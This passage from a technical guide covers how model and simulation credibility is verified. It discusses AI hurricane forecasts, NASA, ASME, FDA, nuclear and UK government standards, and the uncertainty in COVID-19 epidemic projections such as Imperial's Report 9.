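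The network was overconfident even where it was more accurate. It estimated how infectious each disease was more closely than the conventional model did, but in the second epidemic the true value fell just outside its 90% interval. Its intervals were narrow partly because they reflected only uncertainty about the disease's parameters, while the conventional model's also included chance variation between epidemics.

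Results were different on real data from London's first COVID-19 wave. The network's errors in predicting deaths were 29–41% smaller than the conventional model's, but its 90% intervals covered only 39% of outcomes and the conventional model's only 44%. Both did much worse than repeating the latest weekly figure, which had 79% coverage. Neither method had information about lockdowns or changes in behaviour. Their success on the invented epidemics showed that they could handle data that followed their equations, which the London data did not.

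### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters can test an AI model in a way that most users of simulations cannot, because they find out within days whether it was right. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and wind speed of each storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe how its staff score every forecast after the season against their best reconstruction of what the storm did. They also calculate skill:

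skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses only the storm's recent movement and the behavior of past storms. In 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts for 48 hours ahead had an average error of 53 nautical miles, 72% less than the baseline's. To compare models fairly, the staff score them on the same set of forecasts.

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its operations in the 2025 season. Google DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and eastern Pacific tracks better from 48 to 120 hours ahead. It predicted the strength of Atlantic storms about as well as the official forecasts, but in the eastern Pacific specialised hurricane models predicted strength better from 60 hours onwards.

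The model did better still in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September the model's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the center's at five days, and that the two were equally accurate on storm strength. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a gain of up to an extra day of warning. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

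These scores are much stronger evidence than a test on held-back simulation runs, because they compare predictions with real storms that the model had never seen. But the center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share errors. A season's average is also a poor guide to the model's accuracy on a storm unlike any in its training data.

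The European weather centre's AI model rivalled DeepMind's on storm tracks in 2025, but Lowry reports that it forecast storm strength less accurately than the baseline. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, 2026) describe how AI models persistently tend to underestimate storm strength. Their correction cut the error to a third of its previous size for 2025 storms, but as of September they had not extended it to the ensemble forecasts that hurricane forecasters prefer.

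For people deciding whether to evacuate, a forecast's consistency matters as well as its accuracy. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026 had the smallest errors, but at first they changed far more from one update to the next than the official forecasts did. The official forecasters accept slightly larger errors so that their forecasts change gradually.

The National Hurricane Center tested the AI models with partners before using them, and its forecasters now weigh them alongside physics-based models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the two kinds of model make different errors, so comparing them helps show how uncertain a forecast is. He also says the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the center's own track scores for 2025 contradict this at several lead times. Stronger reasons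 to keep forecasters in charge are consistency and their ability to notice when a model has gone wrong.

### NASA's guidance on AI models

NASA's handbook on applying its standard (NASA, 2026) extends the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. The standard applies less to tools such as chatbots and note-takers, unless the exact accuracy of the notes matters, as in validation tests. A surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it imitates and adds its own. If it supports a critical decision, it must go through the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model.

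Under the handbook, analysts should document where the training data came from, explain their choices in building and training the model, and test it on independent data. The handbook describes data selection as perhaps the most significant part of the evidence. The data should cover abnormal as well as normal conditions, and analysts should check them for coincidental patterns. Data can also be too clean, which leaves the model unable to handle noisy real measurements. The network should be complex enough to represent the system but not so complex that it learns coincidences.

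Some of this guidance is hard to apply. NASA suggests showing that there are enough data to fit every model parameter to the confidence the application needs. Dovelos's largest network had 9.8 million parameters and was trained on 256 solutions. Whether that is enough depends on whether each solution counts as one data point or as thousands. NASA also acknowledges that evaluating a commercial AI model may be impossible, because its owner may not reveal how it works or what data it was trained on. Even "open" models often come without their training data.

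Analysts also need to check what independent data a surrogate was tested on. If the engineers test their network on new runs of the plate program, they learn how well it imitates the program, but they need measurements to find out how well it predicts the real plate. If the program holds h constant, no number of extra runs will include a fan that slows down in the heat.

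## Meeting the standards and judging the evidence

Most documents that explain how to check a simulation, including NASA's handbook, are advice. A few are law, such as the US rules on cooling a nuclear reactor. Standards bind nobody until a regulator or employer adopts them or a contract requires them. The difference between advice and law matters less in practice, because a company that ignores a regulator's advice still has to convince the regulator in some other way.

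### The ASME family

ASME publishes separate documents for different parts of the work:

| Document | Edition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| VVUQ 1 | 2022 | Defines the terms; free of charge |
| VVUQ 10 | 2019 | Checking models of solid structures. Supplements give a worked example (10.1, 2012) and explain the role of uncertainty (10.2, 2021) |
| VVUQ 20 | 2009 | Estimating the error of a fluid-flow or heat-transfer model at a test point. A supplement combines many comparisons (20.1, 2024) |
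| VVUQ 30.1 | 2024 | Relating small nuclear test facilities to full-size reactors |
| VVUQ 40 | 2018 | Deciding how much evidence a medical device model needs. A technical report works through the tibial tray (40.1, 2026) |
| VVUQ 50.1 | 2025 | Managing a model from its first requirements to its retirement, mainly in manufacturing |
| VVUQ 60.1 | 2025 | Choosing simulation software |

The engineers with the heated plate would use VVUQ 20 to compare their model with experiment. They could borrow VVUQ 40's method of matching evidence to risk, which ASME also suggests for cars and advanced manufacturing. VVUQ 50.1 explains that a model can go out of date without anyone changing it, as theirs could if a supplier started fitting a weaker fan. None of the VVUQ standards covers epidemics or economies.

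### NASA's standard

NASA wrote its standard because of the Columbia accident. A 2004 report examined which of the accident board's lessons applied across the whole agency, and the standard responded to one of the actions that report called for. The first full version came out in 2008 and the current one in March 2024. The current version contains 43 requirements, which bind a project only if its directives or contracts say so, although NASA highly recommends the standard for simulations that support critical decisions. According to the 2026 handbook, NASA needs the standard more than most organizations because it often builds a single copy of something and can rarely test it where it will operate, whereas makers of commercial aircraft can reduce their risks with many hours of test flights.

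NASA requires that somebody verify and validate the model, but most of its other requirements are only to keep records. For example, analysts must record any sensitivity analysis they did. These records are meant to show whether the work was done, which reports often leave unclear. If a report never mentions sensitivity analysis, a manager can't tell whether the team forgot it, skipped it, or did it and disliked the result.

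Analysts then grade the simulation from 0 to 4 on each of 11 factors. Five factors cover how the developers built the model: the source of their data, verification, validation, technical review and the management of the work. The other six cover one particular use of it: how well that use matches the model's permitted uses, the source of the inputs, uncertainty, sensitivity, review and management. Level 0 means insufficient evidence. Each higher level has several conditions, and a team that misses one gets no partial credit. For validation, the levels are roughly these:

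| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | The model agrees with measurements of the real system in its real environment, for every output and over the full range of operation |
| 3 | It agrees with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs and over much of the range |
| 2 | It agrees with measurements of a similar system, for some important outputs, at points within the range |
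| 1 | The problem is clear and the model's design suits it |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

The plate program would get a 1 because every higher level needs test points within the range of operation. The engineers tested the real plate at 8,000 W/m², but it will run at 12,000. A test at 12,000 W/m² inside the machine would raise the grade, but it would also largely answer the question the simulation was meant to answer. The top grades are therefore easiest to get when engineers can test the operating conditions directly, which is also when they need the simulation least.

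NASA sets no minimum grade. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports any shortfall. NASA also tells analysts not to combine the factors' grades. If the plate program got 4 for its data, 4 for verification, 1 for validation and 3 for each of the other two development factors, its average would be 3, which would hide its most serious weakness, validation.

Analysts who use a model outside its permitted uses or its tested range must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how that could affect the answer. For the plate, the warning might read: "Load is 50% above the only tested load. The temperature rise could reach 137 K, against a limit of 130 K." For the foam that hit Columbia, it would have read: "Debris is 400 times the volume of the largest piece tested. The size and direction of the error are unknown."

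NASA also specifies what the people making the decision must receive along with the result:

- an estimate of the uncertainty in numbers or words, or a clear statement that there isn't one
- an explanation of how the analysts arrived at that estimate
- warnings about missed acceptance criteria, broken assumptions, error messages and known defects
- the grades on all 11 factors, with any gaps between them and the project's thresholds
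- the findings of technical reviews, and the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model
- the risks of relying on the result, and the reasons for accepting them

The standard recommends reporting dissenting technical opinions but does not require it. This is surprising because the standard grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, before which managers did not pursue requests for images of the wing. A project that adopts the standard would do well to require it.

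### Medical devices and drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell most new drugs and higher-risk medical devices in the United States. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends matching the evidence for a simulation to the risk of relying on it. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. In a webinar, the FDA said that it recognises the V&V 40 standard and that the guidance explains how to use it. Recognition allows a manufacturer to cite the standard in an application but doesn't make it compulsory.

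Drug regulators in several countries now share one framework, called M15, which they agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies write common guidelines. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) announced the US version in June and stated that it binds neither the agency nor the public. Companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

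M15 takes model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision from V&V 40, and adds "model impact", which is how far the plan departs from what regulators normally expect. Suppose a company wants to choose a dose for children by simulation instead of the usual trial. If it had no other evidence, all three would be rated high. The company has to justify each rating in a table, which it can show to regulators before doing the work.

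M15 covers a much wider range of models than the FDA's device guidance, including machine learning and simulations of individual people. It recommends that companies write down their analysis plan and technical criteria before they open the data or run the analysis, and that they explain later changes. This makes it harder to loosen a criterion after seeing the result. M15 also encourages companies to test a model against data that were not used to develop it, but calls this essential only in some cases.

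### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's legally binding rule on emergency cooling sets several limits, including a maximum temperature of 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) for the metal tubes around the fuel in an accident. Applicants originally had to calculate this temperature with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In 1988 the commission amended the rule to let them use realistic codes, called best-estimate codes, if they also estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The commission's staff accepted 95% as high enough, which is why reactor analysts rely so much on the 59-run rule.

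The commission approves an "evaluation model", which includes the assumptions, parameter values and procedure for preparing inputs as well as the code. This is sensible because a respected program can give wrong answers if its users set it up badly, as Sleipner's designers did.

The 1988 amendment also covered errors found after approval. Operators had to estimate the effect of each error and report it within 30 days if it changed the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C). They also had to add up the absolute sizes of smaller errors and apply the same threshold to the total, so that errors in opposite directions could not cancel out.

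Regulatory Guide 1.203, from 2005, describes an acceptable way to develop an evaluation model, and applicants may propose another. The guide's 20 steps fall into four parts. Applicants first set the requirements, including the relevant safety measures and a ranking of the physical phenomena. They then assemble experiments to test the model against, build the model, and assess whether it is adequate. If it isn't, they go back and improve it.

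### Aircraft

US aviation rules are also law, and they allow calculation in place of testing only where tests support it. For large aircraft, a manufacturer may use analysis to show that a structure is strong enough only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. It may use calculation to show how the aircraft flies only if the calculation is based on test results and is as accurate as they are. It may analyse a seat's behaviour in a crash instead of testing that seat, but the analysis must build on crash tests of a similar one. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes advice on validating these seat simulations.

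People in the industry call this certification by analysis. In practice, it mostly uses simulation to extend physical tests to nearby cases, such as a seat with a slightly different frame, rather than to replace them. The plate engineers could not meet a rule like this with a single test at two thirds of the working load.

### Policy models

The UK government rewrote its rules on analytical models after an expensive mistake. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line after finding errors in how it had calculated the financial backing bidders needed. An earlier edition of *The Aqua Book*, the government's guide to checking its analysis, traced the guide's origin to that episode.

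The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025) applies to all analysis done in or for government, including by consultants. It uses "shall" for duties and "should" for advice, and says that departments should follow the Aqua Book. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), says that "should" means comply or explain.

The book assigns four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person can take several roles in a quick piece of work, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. A log should record each assumption's likely effect and reliability, who made it and who signed it off. The results should come with an assurance statement that sets out limitations, uncertainty and suitable uses. The book suggests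 a steering group of main users for a large model that several departments share.

Engineers usually have to persuade somebody outside their organisation who can refuse permission. In government, the commissioner who asked for the analysis also approves the results, and the assurer answers to that commissioner. The book encourages departments to bring in outside reviewers for complex and risky work, but no equivalent of a nuclear regulator has to agree before a minister uses a model.

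The two fields also use "validation" differently. NASA's definition is about accuracy, while the Aqua Book's is about ensuring that the analysis "meets the needs of its intended users". The book's guidance includes testing a model's concepts and performance, but an official could still truthfully call a policy model validated because it answers the minister's question. An engineer might then assume that somebody had compared the model with data. A reviewer should ask which meaning the writer intends.

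Engineering and policy differ most in what happens when the evidence isn't ready. A reactor without adequate evidence stays unlicensed, which is usually safe. A government facing an epidemic can't put off deciding, because doing nothing is also a decision. The Aqua Book therefore lets urgent work skip some steps when the need outweighs the risk of poor quality, and tells analysts to state which checks they had no time to do. This is reasonable if the analysts do those checks before the next decision that relies on the model.

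### Whether maturity levels measure anything useful

NASA's grades are one example of a maturity scale. Another is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano published at Sandia National Laboratories in 2007. It scores six elements of the work:

| Element | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | How much detail of the real object the team kept |
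| Physics and material models | How far the formulas rest on established physics instead of fits to data |
| Code verification | How well the team tested the program for mistakes |
| Solution verification | How well it estimated numerical error and checked its inputs |
| Model validation | How carefully it measured accuracy against experiments |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | How fully it identified the uncertainties and carried them through |

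Each element gets a score from 0 to 3. At level 0, the team has relied on judgement with little or no assessment, which may be enough for exploring ideas. Level 1 involves some informal assessment and suits early design. Level 2 requires formal assessment and some peer review. Level 3 requires independent peer review of nearly everything and is meant for decisions that rest mainly on simulation. A score is useful only when compared with the level the decision needs.

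One objection to such scales is that they score process rather than accuracy. A team can get the PCMM's top score for validation by measuring the model's error thoroughly, even if that error is 30 K, while a back-of-the-envelope formula could score 0 and be right. Good process doesn't always prevent mistakes either. The UK's Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its quality assurance failed to catch. An independent reviewer later praised the team's culture of openness and taking responsibility, but that culture hadn't prevented the error.

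The objection applies less to NASA's scale, which requires results at level 2 and above to compare favourably with the measurements. A model with a known 30 K error should therefore not get past level 1. But the project decides what counts as favourable. At a minimum, NASA asks that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the data overlap, and poor sensors make this easier by widening the data's range.

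A better reply from supporters of maturity scales is that accuracy inside the tests can mislead about accuracy outside them. A score based only on Crater's test record would have reassured the engineers, but one that also took account of how closely the tests resembled the foam strike would have been very low. When nobody has measured the quantity of interest under the conditions of use, the simulation's accuracy there is unknown, and the quality of the work is part of the little evidence available.

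Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. A 0 for validation means that nobody knows how wrong the model is, whatever its reputation. A 3 or 4 means that somebody has checked the model carefully, but the reader still needs to know how large an error they found. Scores are also more trustworthy when somebody outside the team assigns them. For its top grade in technical review, NASA wants independent reviewers to reproduce outcomes, such as the validation results, themselves.

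### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with little time should first check how far the intended use is from the tests, because the answer can make the other questions irrelevant. The reviewer should then check whatever could reverse the decision. For the plate, that is the value of h at the working load, since the plate fails if h is below about 92. If an answer is missing, the simulation may still be right. The reviewer can ask for another test, a wider margin or a narrower use, or tell the decision-maker what nobody has checked.

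| Question | Evidence that answers it | What does not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What decision is the simulation for, and how accurate must it be? | A statement of the use, the quantity of interest and the tolerance, dated before the results | A tolerance that first appears beside the results |
| How far is the use from the tests? | The tested range of each important input beside its value in use, with physical reasons to trust any extrapolation | "The model has been validated" |
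| Does the code solve its equations? | Tests at the expected order of accuracy, covering the options that this run used | The fame of the software, or agreement with another unverified code |
| How large is the numerical error in this run? | The quantity of interest on at least three grids, with the observed order | A fine-looking mesh, or the difference between two grids |
| Did the team test the model on data it had not used for tuning? | A list showing which data went into calibration and which into validation, ideally with blind predictions | A close fit to the calibration data |
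| How wrong was the model? | The error and its uncertainty range, in the units of the decision | "Good agreement", or an error lying within the noise of poor data |
| Where did the inputs come from? | A source for each range or distribution, and a check on whether inputs vary together | A flat distribution with no explanation |
| Which uncertainties did the team leave out? | A list that covers the inputs, numerical error, model discrepancy and scenario | A narrow interval from varying the inputs alone |
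| What would change the decision? | The margin beside the uncertainty, and the input values at which the answer flips | A single best estimate |
| Who chose the assumptions? (especially for policy models) | A log with names, reasons and the effect of each assumption | A statement that experts agreed them |
| How did earlier predictions turn out? | A record of past forecasts, including the bad ones, with the share of outcomes inside the stated ranges | A few well-chosen successes |
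| Who checked the work, and did anyone disagree? | The reviewers' names and employers, what they reran, and any dissent in the dissenters' own words | "Peer reviewed" |
| Could somebody else repeat it? | The exact code version, input files, scripts and random seeds | A description of the method |

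## Using epidemic models in a pandemic

Epidemic models are harder to test than engineering models because people change their behaviour when they hear about a disease and again when the government responds. If a country stays at home because of a projection, the projected deaths don't happen, and nobody can rerun the epidemic to find out whether they would have happened otherwise.

### How an individual-based model works

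The simplest epidemic models count only how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. An individual-based model simulates each person separately. The best-known British example is CovidSim, which Imperial College London adapted from a model for planning against pandemic influenza. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare policies for COVID-19 in Great Britain and the United States.

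The program first builds an artificial population. It uses census data to give people ages and households, places schools where people live, and assigns workplaces according to commuting distances. It then infects some people and simulates the spread over time. Infectious people can infect others at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where they are more likely to meet people who live nearby. Random draws decide who catches the disease. Infected people who develop symptoms do so after about five days. They may then need hospital treatment or intensive care, or die, with probabilities that depend on age.

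A policy changes how often people meet. The Imperial team assumed that general social distancing would cut contacts by 75% in the community and 25% at work, but raise them by 25% at home. The team also assumed that 70% of households would comply when somebody with symptoms had to isolate. It described these assumptions as plausible and mostly pessimistic.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The team based its value of 2.4 on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. It then adjusted the number of infections entering the country from early January onwards so that the model matched the deaths recorded by 14 March. This calibration used all the data on the few British deaths by then, so the team had none left for validation.

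### What Report 9 concluded

The team published Report 9 on 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's first lockdown. It compares mitigation, which slows an epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which pushes the reproduction number below 1 so that cases fall. These are its results for Great Britain with R₀ at 2.4:

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive-care beds, compared with about 5,000 available |
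|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times |
| Mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times |
| Suppression: case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000 | About twice |
| Suppression: case isolation, distancing for everyone and closure of schools and universities | 12,000 | About a quarter |
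| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700 | About a quarter |

In the suppression rows, distancing and closures start when intensive-care units diagnose more than 60 new COVID-19 patients in a week, and stop when the weekly number falls below 15. The death counts cover two years.

The team concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, a view they had reached only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and the UK doubled the estimated demand for intensive care. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, say that CovidSim played an important part in moving the UK government towards suppression.

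### How uncertain the figures were

Each figure in that table comes from one set of input values. Edeling and colleagues studied how much the figures would change if those values were somewhat wrong. They counted 940 input parameters, many of which the COVID-19 runs did not use, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 for trial studies and kept the 19 that appeared to matter. They gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution between limits taken from data or expert opinion, then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, both of which included all four measures.

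In Report 9, the first scenario gave 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that number, and the worst outcomes were around 50,000, five to six times the original figure. The original figure was near the lower edge of the range containing the middle 68% of outcomes, so roughly five in six runs gave more deaths. The second scenario used an R₀ of 2.6 and much later triggers, and the original settings again gave a result near the lower edge of the range. With those settings, the model reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other reasonable inputs it could do so in under 200.

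Edeling and colleagues also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty by dividing the relative spread of the outputs by the relative spread of the inputs. The ratio was about three in the first scenario and two in the second. If the inputs typically varied by 10% of their average values, the predicted deaths would vary by about 30% in the first scenario and 20% in the second.

Any realistic epidemic model will amplify errors because infections multiply. This sensitivity is not in itself a defect in the code, and a model that lacked it would be worse. A 1% error in the heat supplied to the plate changes its temperature rise by 1%, but an epidemic that grows 2.6-fold every 6.5 days, instead of 2.4-fold, is more than twice as large after ten rounds of infection.

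According to first-order Sobol indices, three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the first scenario and two thirds in the second: the time between catching the disease and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The last two describe how people respond to a policy, which laboratories cannot measure in advance. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from another individual-based model, in which public uptake of the measures and the ability to trace contacts were crucial.

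The intervals assume that the inputs are independent and have flat distributions, so the "68%" is not the probability that deaths would fall in the range. The original figures lie near the lower edge, which suggests that the chosen input ranges leaned towards worse outcomes than the Imperial team's values, although that team had called its own assumptions pessimistic.

Comparison with the actual epidemic showed errors beyond those in the inputs that were varied. The first scenario clearly underpredicted British deaths. The second came closer, but its range did not capture them well either. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both, and Edeling and colleagues concluded that the real one must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Using triggers estimated from data did not fix the problem. Varying the 19 inputs could not reveal an error in R₀ or the starting date, because each scenario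 held both fixed.

### Rerunning the code

Edeling and colleagues reproduced Report 9's results exactly with the original, unpublished version of the code, but only on the Azure cloud service. They could not reproduce them on a Linux computer and did not investigate why, because Imperial no longer supported that version. Other researchers also reproduced CovidSim's results. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files that regenerate the main UK tables. CODECHECK, a scheme in which outsiders rerun published code, issued a certificate for them.

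These checks rebut the criticism that nobody could repeat the work, but a repeatable program can still contain mistakes. Differences between reruns were also a small part of the uncertainty. The newer public version, which averages over several random runs, gives 9,500 deaths where Report 9 gave 8,700, a difference of 9%, whereas reasonable changes to the inputs could multiply the estimated deaths by five.

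### Which conclusions survive

Edeling and colleagues stress that the Imperial team never claimed its settings would match the death counts of the following months. The team's main message was that governments would have to combine several measures. This is a good defence of the team, but not of every number in the report. Whether a conclusion still holds depends on how large an error would overturn it.

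The warning about doing nothing holds up well, and a reader can nearly reproduce it by hand. In the model, 81% of the population catches the disease and 0.9% of those infected die. For 65 million people, that is about 470,000 deaths, close to the reported 510,000. The team's range for the fatality rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, which would put the death toll between roughly 230,000 and 790,000. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) later fitted a different model to English data and estimated a rate of 1.0% at the start of the first wave. That work also came from Imperial, but it used antibody surveys and hospital records that did not exist in March 2020.

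The case against mitigation also holds. Projected demand for intensive care under mitigation was at least eight times the supply, so hospitals would have run out of beds even if the team had overestimated demand by a factor of four.

The figure of 8,700 deaths failed as a forecast, and nobody should have told a minister that the four measures would hold deaths to around 9,000. Knock and colleagues estimated R₀ at 2.8, above the highest value in Report 9, and put first-wave deaths in England at 48,600.

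The comparison between packages of measures is harder to judge. Closing schools and universities instead of quarantining households cuts simulated deaths from 85,000 to 12,000, a gap large enough to remain despite considerable error in the inputs. But the team assumed that children transmit the virus as much as adults do, and doubled contact rates in schools to match past influenza epidemics. If children transmitted COVID-19 less, the advantage of closing schools would shrink. Edeling and colleagues simulated only the package with all four measures, so their study does not compare these two. An analyst could test the ranking by running both packages with the same randomly sampled inputs and counting how often the order changes. As with the tibial tray sizes, the order may be much more certain than either result, because an overestimate of R₀ raises both death tolls.

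Report 9 also can't show how many deaths the lockdown prevented. Its estimate of 510,000 deaths assumes that people would carry on as normal while the disease spread, which the team itself called unlikely. People who stay at home out of fear save lives without any government order. The difference between 510,000 and the actual toll therefore overstates the effect of policy, by an amount the report does not estimate. The team also left out the economic and social costs of suppression, although it called them enormous.

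### Judging a projection whose conditions never occurred

A forecast predicts what will happen, so anyone can compare it with events, whereas a scenario projection predicts what would happen under assumed conditions that usually don't hold. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, divide the difference between a projection and reality into scenario error, which arises because the world did not follow the assumed conditions, and model error, which would remain if it had.

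Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if half the population accepts a vaccine. Only 40% accept it, and there are 10,000 admissions, so the projection looks perfect. But if half had accepted it, there would have been only 7,000. The model was 3,000 too high for the conditions it assumed, and the low uptake hid this error by adding 3,000 admissions. Howerton and Lessler would add the two differences and report a total error of 6,000. A health department that trusted the model because of its apparent success would underestimate the vaccine's benefit next time.

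Nobody observes the 7,000, so the model error has to be estimated without it. Howerton and Lessler described three ways to do this and tested them on a simulated epidemic in 50 places, where they knew the true answers. Ten imperfect models projected infections at 30% and 50% vaccination, and actual uptake in each place fell between the two.

| Method | What it needs | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
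| Judge only the scenarios that came close to reality | A rule for how close is close enough | Biased for both vaccination levels |
| Rerun each model with the conditions that occurred, then work out how its error changes with those conditions | Modellers who rerun their models without using hindsight | Matched the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 cases |
| Use differences between places to estimate what would have happened under the assumed conditions | Good data on why places differ | Matched the true spread of errors in 10 of 20 cases |

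In most cases they still recommend estimating what would have happened, although rerunning the models did better in the test. The test assumed honest and exact reruns, but a real team that knows the answer has a reason to adjust its model. Estimating what would have happened avoids that problem, but a simple statistical fit can miss effects such as herd immunity, so they suggest doing both where possible. Even the better result may be optimistic for real epidemics, because the invented models were very similar to the truth and the data were perfect.

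Report 9 shows that the boundary between scenario error and model error is partly a matter of choice. Some of the shortfall in its predicted deaths is scenario error if R₀ is part of the scenario, as Edeling and colleagues treat it, but model error if the modellers were responsible for estimating R₀. Howerton and Lessler accept that an analyst can classify such assumptions either way, and advise writing an evaluation plan when designing the scenarios so that nobody can reclassify errors later to make a model look better. They also advise basing scenarios on measurable quantities, such as vaccine uptake, and making projections for many places where those quantities will vary.

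### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The largest attempt to check projections of this kind was made in the United States. From December 2020, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same four scenarios, three months to a year ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022.

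They examined the scenarios separately from the models. Most rounds varied two conditions, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant, and set a low and a high value for each. Of the 19 conditions they could check, 14 fell between the two values for most of the period. But in half of the rounds, a variant nobody had anticipated invalidated the assumptions, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The hub cancelled another round because Omicron appeared before that round was released.

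The evaluation covered only the weeks and scenarios that stayed closest to reality, 31% of the total. The hub combined the teams' projections with a method that preserves disagreement. If one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 admissions and another 5,000 to 6,000, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 3,000 to 4,000, which neither model considers likely. The hub's method keeps both possibilities, though it trims the most extreme values. The combined 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, while those of a typical single model contained only about 40%. The combined intervals were still too narrow, but a government relying on one team would have been much worse off.

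The combined projections scored 39–58% better than assuming that numbers would stay at their current level. They scored worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those forecasts used much more recent data. Predicting turning points was harder. The projections correctly classified the trend as rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, against 33% for random guesses, and predicted only 24% of the rises, when hospitals most need a warning. They did well in the first Omicron wave, when early data from South Africa helped the hub to design realistic scenarios. The scenarios had also covered Delta's transmissibility, but the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, mostly because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people's behaviour changed.

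This evaluation used the method that Howerton and Lessler later recommended only as a last resort. The retained scenarios were close to reality but not identical, so the scores still mix the two kinds of error. The results showed some sign of this. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the best projections, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a less realistic scenario or a longer period scored at least as well, so the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

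Scenarios are best suited to comparing policies, but the evaluation did not test that use either. US health officials used two of the rounds in deciding to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022. For that decision, the difference between the projections with and without boosters mattered more than either total, but the evaluation did not score such differences.

### The Covid Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

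Scenario projections can also be about the past. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the first lockdown should have started a week earlier. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) says that modelling shows a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The report's executive summary used firmer wording, saying that modelling "has established" a 48% reduction in deaths.

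The figure comes from Knock and colleagues, who fitted a compartmental model, not CovidSim, to deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys, then ran it again with the lockdown a week earlier. First-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval from 15,900 to 38,400. Subtracting that interval from 48,600 gives about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. The interval does not allow for every fault in the model, which put the peak of care-home deaths too low and slightly too late.

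On 19 February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates official statistics in the UK, told the Inquiry in a letter that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the figure and could mislead the public. It also objected that the summary attributed the whole reduction to the lockdown. Neil Ferguson, who gave the evidence to the Inquiry, had confirmed to the regulator that the model brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March.

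The second objection is more serious. In the model, people start to cut their contacts around 9 March and the lockdown follows on 16 March. In the summary's version, nothing changes until 16 March, so the epidemic has an extra week of faster growth and the saving should be smaller. Neither the letter nor the paper gives a figure for that case. The Inquiry found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, so a government facing the next epidemic would also want to know how much each step contributes.

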